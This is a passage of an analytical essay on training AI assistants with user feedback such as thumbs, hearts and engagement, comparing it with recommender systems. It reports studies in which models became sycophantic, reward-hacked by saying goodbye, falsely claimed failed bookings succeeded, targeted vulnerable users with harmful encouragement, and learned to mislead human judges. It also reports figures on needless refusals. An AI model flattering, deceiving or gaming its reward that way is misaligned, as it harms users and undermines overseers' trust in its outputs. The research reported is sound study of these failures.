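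HH shows why return visits are not enough to judge an assistant. It did better than other versions on daily returns, which favoured releasing it, but people may come back because an assistant solves their problems or because it tells them they are brilliant. A longer test would help if people tire of flattery, but some may never do so. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some of them protested that its replacement was cold, according to Fortune (2026). They were evidently strongly attached to it, but that doesn't show whether it was good for them.

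OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding makes it hard to treat frequent use as evidence that someone is doing well.

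OpenAI still wanted people to use ChatGPT more. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A business goal like this can influence which version of a model a company releases, even though it is not a training reward.

### How much of the flattery came from thumbs

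OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, in what it called an early assessment, it described several changes that may each have contributed. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem, which fits the evidence on how judges choose between answers. Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs reward or compares HH with an otherwise identical version trained without it, so we can't tell whether thumbs caused most of the flattery or only a little of it.

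The press reports are more definite, though they don't give a figure either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Users may have shown what they liked through more than thumbs. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted on a personal website, describes training on users' choices between two answers that ChatGPT showed side by side, which it did millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' signals did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

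OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't explain the flattery in GG. But in its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs as a routine part of how it shapes its models, so GG may have learned from them in some other way.

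To measure the effect of thumbs, OpenAI would have to train the same model several times, changing only the weight on thumbs, and compare the results.

### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta with a different reaction, the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would get a heart, using a million messages selected so that 10% had one.

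Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on data from paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
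| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised the number of hearts by 28% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). The interval for the smaller weight was 1% to 19%. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though many came from the same people.

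Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are informative. A gap of 0.25 points means an annotator would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. The loss was therefore real but modest, at least as measured by the helpfulness reward model.

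The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the largest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

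Most of the other changes were in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and tended to score justified refusals low. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, because filtering the data had barely helped.

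Hearts had seemed a promising target because they were correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. But ten points is a very large difference for a reaction as rare as a heart. If the share refers to all messages, the 28% gain in the live test was a rise of only 0.028 points, which would correspond to about 0.02% higher odds of staying active. The relationship also may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to press hearts and to come back.

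The live test shows convincingly that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction. It doesn't show that users were better off, or even that they used the chatbot more, because the researchers report only the change in hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts in a later version only when the response also scores well on helpfulness, which should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye at random.

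### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Meta used week-long randomised tests to measure engagement when it developed its chat characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from between then and April 2025. In tests after the launch, Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one.

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week, such as days, in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is total engagement divided by the number of people who engaged at least once. Meta doesn't disclose which behaviour it counted as engagement. Depth can fall when a new version attracts casual users, even if nobody uses the characters less.

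Seven of the eight public versions raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table shows results for two of the successful versions and the one that failed.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had looked very successful beforehand. On users' messages, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned to exploit quirks of the reward model that didn't reflect what users found engaging. The breadth figure supports this conclusion, because a rush of casual users would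 probably have raised it.

Reward models overestimated progress even when training went well. Before the launch, people preferred each new version to the last 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model estimated 53.6% to 57.6%. After version 12, Meta decided to keep the reward model's win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and versions 13 to 15 brought gains again. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failure, and another product might need a different limit.

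The data also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 picked the preferred response in 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.2% of October's (guessing would get 50%). Training on prompts sent to the latest version of the assistant gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts sent to older versions.

Some of the gains had little to do with feedback. Breadth rose by 1.7% when the characters could create pictures on request, and by another 2.1% in the next version, partly because they offered pictures unprompted.

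Meta's stated goal was engagement, which can rise while users' welfare falls, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The seven successes therefore don't show that users benefited. Nie and colleagues do report improvements that users would probably welcome, such as a fall in the characters' needless refusals from over 20% to under 5%. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. The lower score may not matter much in a chat character, but it would in an assistant that helps with homework.

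### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding thumbs directly

In a small study, Meta's models for predicting a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes ranked versions of the characters much as the annotators' reward model did. Nie and colleagues still decided against using such predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often ignore the button when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then press it after the final answer. The predictor therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
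- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The predictor gives those phrases some of the credit.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. The predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the response.
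- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

The timing of thumbs causes the predictor to favour the wrong responses. Topic and the user's earlier mood cause a different problem because they are the same for every response the assistant might give to a message. A predictor that relies on them gives all those responses similar scores, which makes it nearly useless for training even if it looks accurate on a log of past conversations.

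Nie and colleagues don't give figures for these biases, but the goodbyes in the "love" experiment support the point about endings.

Meta instead used the predictions to help choose training examples. For each message, the system wrote several responses, ranked them using predicted thumbs and replies alongside the annotators' reward model, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. The characters then learned to imitate these responses. This is safer than direct reinforcement learning because the system can only choose among responses that existing models write. With a direct reward, training can keep pushing the assistant towards stranger responses as long as the score rises. Choosing the best of several responses still favours whatever the predictor overvalues, but less strongly.

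Correcting the reward doesn't remove every bad habit. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations. Flattery could spread in the same way, which is another reason not to assume that a sycophantic model learned the habit entirely from thumbs.

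### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Live tests are unsuitable for finding out whether an assistant would learn to harm vulnerable people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), five months before OpenAI's update. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using KTO, the method that learns from unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and rated the responses.

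In one setting, users asked for help with a temptation such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to responses that encouraged them. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users also asked political questions, or wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model had already been through safety training, and its answers were mostly harmless at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views.

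These results are unsurprising if every user rewards such behaviour. In the more important experiment, only 2% of users in the drug-use setting were susceptible. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest reasonable advice. The table shows why, using a simplified example with 100 users in which susceptible users approve only of encouragement and the others approve only of good advice.

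| Assistant's behaviour | Approval from 98 ordinary users | Approval from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The assistant has to work out who is susceptible to get the highest total. The users' descriptions contained clues, since the researchers had asked for susceptible characters who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the users weren't described as gullible. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about them, whereas a user may have spent an hour describing their life to it.

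Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behaviour, which is triggered by clues those tests don't include. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same on them as before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores, but most of the harmful behaviour remained even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but it sometimes changed the harmful behaviour instead of stopping it. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

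The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful responses, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues decided what the susceptible users would approve of, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

The GPT-4o update later confirmed part of their concern, since an assistant trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings became sycophantic while its tests looked good. But HH flattered people so openly that they noticed within days, and neither OpenAI's accounts nor the press reports show that it had learned to single out susceptible users. There are many such users. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after August 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Because they are such a small share of users, what happened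 to them would hardly affect an average across all users.

### A small model that learns every night

An assistant can also learn the wrong lesson from a user who is only being polite. *Learning through Discernment* tests what happens when a small model updates itself every night from the day's reactions. In most of the experiments, the model had 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, and did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The study covers 127 simulated "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

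When the judge had access to the true outcome of each purchase, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near there. When the model judged its own work, it improved almost as fast at first, then lost most of the gain by the end of the second week. Giving it the user's reaction as well didn't prevent the loss. Five such models ran for a year and ended with an average score of 5.

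The study then used a separate model to score the users' reactions, one that the nightly training couldn't change. An early version of this model scored polite resignation as approval. One simulated user, who had wanted a pair of loafers and got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The scoring model gave this its top score, so the training reinforced the failed attempt. Three of the five lives with that version collapsed after the first night, and the assistants almost stopped buying anything.

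A later version of the classifier ignored reactions that didn't clearly show whether the assistant had succeeded. It misclassified 1.0% of the messages in which users politely complained or gave up as successes, down from 15.8%. In four of five training runs with this classifier, the assistant scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the model trained on true outcomes. In the fifth run, its score collapsed after it learned from a single message in which a user politely gave up.

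By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the model that knew the true outcomes. The small number of lessons may explain the decline, but the study didn't test this. Limiting the model that knew the true outcomes to two lessons a day could test it.

Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed has mostly failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

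The skill involved was very simple. The model completed a purchase in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after training on true outcomes, but the products it bought matched the requests no better. A large assistant that learns from millions of conversations is also unlikely to collapse because of one misleading reaction. It could still learn from politeness if many users are polite about the same kind of failure.

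In the last experiment, the model worked in customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had changed their bookings or orders correctly. Customers often thanked it for work it had done wrong, and 80% of the lessons it took from their reactions came from failed work. When a larger version with 1.7 billion parameters learned from customers' reactions, its score on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days. When it learned from true outcomes instead, that score rose from 28% to 35%, although its scores in other areas fell. Interpreting the customers' reactions more accurately wouldn't have helped, because their thanks were sincere.

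## How choosing an item differs from writing an answer

The customers in that simulation sincerely thanked an assistant for work it had done wrong. A film viewer can't easily make the same mistake, because if she thinks she enjoyed a film, she did. Several such differences affect how far the evidence on recommender systems applies to assistants, and writers disagree about how much they matter.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel expect AI assistants to repeat the history of social media because the business model is the same. Platforms funded by advertising need people's attention, and ranking by engagement gave them more of it by amplifying outrage. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026, and within six weeks their annualized revenue exceeded $100 million. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence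 the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that advertising puts pressure on the product's design, which can drift towards flattery even if no advertiser influences an answer. Their argument explains why a company might want engagement, but it is a forecast, and it doesn't show that training on feedback works the same way in social media and assistants.

Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) is more hopeful. It compares a social feed to a waiter who sees a customer glance at the cakes and brings cake instead of the omelette she ordered. With a language model, people can say what they want. This advantage concerns how people use an assistant more than how companies train one. Someone can ask for frank criticism of a business plan and still get flattery, because earlier users gave flattering answers a thumbs up.

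Researchers made the connection before either essay. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, treat recommender systems as a case of the general problem of making AI act on people's values. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that people had long asked whether recommenders should follow stated or implied preferences. They argue that RLHF combines this question with the problem of reward hacking.

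### Selecting items and changing answers

A recommender picks from things other people made, whereas training changes what an assistant writes. The blog post *Stop predicting CTR, start optimizing* (CTR is click-through rate) says that no stage of training teaches a ranking model to maximise the final ranking score. The recommender still optimises that score, because it sorts items by it and shows the top of the list.

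A small example shows what selection does. Suppose people's approval of an answer is the sum of two things:

approval = quality + flattery

Quality and flattery are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the most approved of ten answers has about 2.18 points more approval than the average answer. Quality and flattery contribute equally to this:

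rise in each = 1.54 × √2 / 2 ≈ 1.09

The calculation is the same for ten answers written by one assistant as for ten videos uploaded by different people. Recommenders usually select from far more than ten candidates, so they can increase flattery more than selecting from ten would.

| Number of candidates | Rise in quality, and also in flattery |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 |
| 1,700 (about what X gathers for one feed) | 2.40 |
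| 1,000,000 | 3.44 |

Choosing from a million candidates instead of ten only triples the effect, and a recommender cannot show anything more flattering than the most flattering item in its catalogue. Training is not limited to the original answers in this way. Suppose developers sample ten answers per question, select a winner for each, train the assistant until its average answer is as good and as flattering as those winners, and then repeat the process. If the spread of the answers stays the same, five rounds raise flattery by 5.4 points. Developers would need roughly 75 trillion candidates to reach that level by selecting from the original answers. Real training would slow down if the answers became more alike, but it can still produce answers outside the original range.

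Quality has risen just as much so far, so users may be delighted. The trouble starts when answers are already clear and correct, because quality can't rise much further. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.2 while that of flattery stays at 1, picking the best of ten raises flattery by 1.51 and quality by only 0.06. Nearly all further approval then comes from flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise explains the problem as training on preferences amplifying an existing habit. The GPT-4o episode fits this account but doesn't prove it.

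### Optimising a reward model too far

The example assumes that developers can measure approval exactly. A reward model only estimates it, and it overrates many of the answers it scores highest. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but real quality stops improving or falls, as seems to have happened with version 12 of Meta's chat characters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, was the first work to measure the pattern systematically. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. As the assistant moved away from its starting point, its true score first rose and then declined. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which shows how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For picking the best of N answers, the standard formula is

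K = ln N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.4 for ten answers and 8.0 for 8,192. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same rise and decline occurs when developers only pick the best of several answers, and quality also deteriorates in direct preference optimisation. Picking the best answer involves selection but no training, so recommenders can over-optimise too.

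More feedback helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much quality can rise after M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second part follows because M comparisons, with two answers each, cover at most 2M answers. In their model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so a system that picks one can expect only average quality. The most a system can gain over that average is the advantage of the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected best of n draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n.

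Real reward models do learn about answers outside their data, but the formula still described them well. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a large reward model, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

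The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the preferences. But no people judged the answers, and the researchers selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training an assistant on the scores. They advise letting an assistant move away from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of feedback grows. A recommender's catalogue automatically sets a crude limit of this kind, but an assistant's developers have to impose one.

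### Who can judge the result

A viewer knows best whether she enjoyed a film, but a user may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct, so training on approval could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer. After the models were trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, people approved about 9 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions answered wrongly both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the answers before training and 70.2% after.

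In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that its models had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passages at all. The three researchers supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experimental settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

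In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that people with limited time can't check a long article either. That is a fair description of many users, but it makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. Training on approval is most likely to teach a model to mislead when the judge lacks the evidence to spot a mistake. A company can give that evidence to paid annotators and reward models, but often not to users, who may be asking because they don't know the answer.

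Viewers can also misjudge what they watch. Someone can enjoy a video about a miracle cure without knowing that its claims are false. Stray and colleagues note that checking a news video may require finding and questioning a witness, which click records cannot replace. They also cite evidence that many people watch more television than they approve of in retrospect. The contrast is therefore between judging enjoyment and judging facts, and recommender systems involve both.

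Developers can check some of an assistant's answers without relying on user approval, for example by running a program or checking a sum, but they have no independent test of whether a film is enjoyable. Nie and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants built for useful work, which have objective tests, and chat characters, whose goals are subjective. User approval is least trustworthy for factual and technical answers, which developers can often test in better ways.

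### One person's taste or everyone's

A recommender predicts how a particular person will respond, while RLHF usually pools many people's judgements into one reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A system that learns each person's taste can satisfy everybody. A pooled reward model that fits these choices scores short answers higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

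An assistant trained hard on that score will always answer briefly, so 40% of its users will get the kind of answer they like less.

Lambert and colleagues call the idea that one model can represent many people's preferences a presumption, meaning that developers rely on it without a settled theory behind it. Economists disagree about whether preferences can be combined this way. In the work Lambert and colleagues reviewed, reward models agreed with people about 60% to 75% of the time. They also warn that averaging can erase the views of minorities.

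The contrast is less sharp in practice. A user can ask for a one-sentence answer, and the reward model can factor that request into its score. Recommenders also pool other people's ratings to predict what a new user will like, and X applies the same weights to everyone's predicted reactions.

Pooling also has a benefit, because one person's fondness for flattery barely affects a reward model trained on feedback from thousands of people, while a personalised assistant could learn to indulge it. But simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that an assistant can still learn to do this under pooled training if it has enough clues about who it is talking to.

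### Thousands of ratings or one

A popular film may receive thousands of ratings, whereas most of an assistant's answers are shown once, to one person, so they rarely get more than one rating. If individual film ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an average of 1,000 ratings has a standard error of only 0.03 stars. If a recommender overrates a film, the viewers it recommends the film to will also give it low ratings, which will correct the estimate.

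The number of possible answers is enormous. If a writer had only two choices for each of 100 words, there would be about 10³⁰ versions. No company can collect feedback on more than a tiny fraction of them, so the reward model has to score new answers by their resemblance to answers that already have feedback.

However, some traits recur in millions of answers, and a company can collect a great deal of feedback on those. It can learn that people dislike needless refusals even if it never sees the same refusal twice. A mistake about a trait can also affect many answers. If a recommender misjudges one film, it puts that film in the wrong place, but the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from hearts appeared in all sorts of conversations. Collecting more hearts wouldn't have fixed this, because the hearts themselves were biased.

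How much the two tasks differ also depends on the recommender. A post on X may matter for only a few hours, while a film stays in the catalogue for years. X's recommender must therefore predict reactions to a post before many people have seen it, much as a reward model must score an answer before anyone has read it. This makes evidence from fast-moving feeds a better guide to assistants on this point than evidence from film ratings.

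### What a long session means

Someone who watches six episodes of a series probably likes it, but someone who sends an assistant six messages about a broken printer probably hasn't fixed it yet. Suppose an assistant's first answer solves 80% of problems, and 30% of users whose problem is solved send another message, compared with 80% of the other users.

| First answer | Share of all users | Chance of another message | Share of continued conversations |
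|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Fails | 20% | 80% | 40% |

A developer who rewarded continued conversation would give failures more than twice the reward of successes. This is true only because the users have a task to finish. Users come to Meta's chat characters for conversation, so a reply within ten minutes can reasonably count as a sign of interest there.

Long use is ambiguous in recommenders too, as the extra browsing on MovieLens showed. Stray and colleagues argue that recommenders cause fewer problems when people express their intentions clearly, as in a search engine or shop, than when they scroll an endless feed. An assistant that answers questions resembles the search engine more than the feed.

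Companies can still make an assistant more like a feed. Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom complained that AI companies pester users with follow-up questions to increase engagement, according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. But Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions after training on hearts, so not every kind of feedback encourages them. A follow-up question can also help the user by preventing a useless answer.

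Developers can combine data on how much people use a product with other measures. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system for conversations about wellbeing that learns from users' behaviour. Its developers gave weight to signs of therapeutic progress so that they wouldn't reward retention alone, and they planned to stop the live trial if distress or complaints rose. They acknowledge that the same method could serve a product that cared only about engagement.

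### People who never give feedback

A user may give a thumbs up to a persuasive email that spreads a lie about a colleague, who has no way to rate it. This is a serious gap in feedback on assistants, but recommenders have it too. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that satisfy drivers by sending them through quiet neighbourhoods, to the dissatisfaction of residents. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) likewise criticises engagement targets on social media for leaving out people who don't use a platform but suffer from the misinformation and polarisation on it.

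In practice, more people can object to a recommended post than to an assistant's answer. A post in a feed reaches many people, and some may report it or vote it down even if its intended audience loves it. An answer in a private chat usually has one reader, who may benefit from the harm it does to others. Collecting more thumbs from users won't reveal that harm, so a developer needs separate rules or judges to represent everyone else. Recommenders need them too, but they have a wider range of complaints to learn from.

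### Where the comparison is closest

Companion chatbots are more like entertainment platforms than search engines. Their users are good judges of whether they enjoyed a conversation, and a long conversation may well be a pleasant one. On Meta's service, people can create and share characters, so users also choose from a catalogue before the assistant writes anything. Nie and colleagues limited each character to 3% of the conversations they selected for training, so that a few popular characters wouldn't dominate. Evidence that engagement can rise while people become worse off applies directly to companion chatbots. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which is related to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, states explicitly that its model of users and engagement-seeking algorithms also covers language models that seek approval.

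Personalisation also makes ordinary assistants more like recommenders. An assistant that remembers what pleased a user no longer relies only on judgements pooled from many users. It can give short answers to someone who wants them, but it can also learn which compliments that person responds to. Unlike a video service, it can then write new ones for them.

Recommenders can also resemble assistants, because the people who create the items respond to the ranking. Brady and Finkel describe how users who receive likes and shares for expressing outrage learn to post more of it. The next ranking then selects from angrier posts, and creators learn from the top-ranked ones to express even more outrage. Selection repeats as in the flattery example, but creators' imitation takes the place of training. Over several years, a feed can therefore move well beyond the range of posts it started with.

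A ranking formula probably changes a catalogue more slowly and less uniformly than training changes a model, because creators have their own aims and copy one another imperfectly. The change may also be harder to reverse. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier model in about a day, but a platform that restores an old ranking formula still has the creators and catalogue that developed under the new one.
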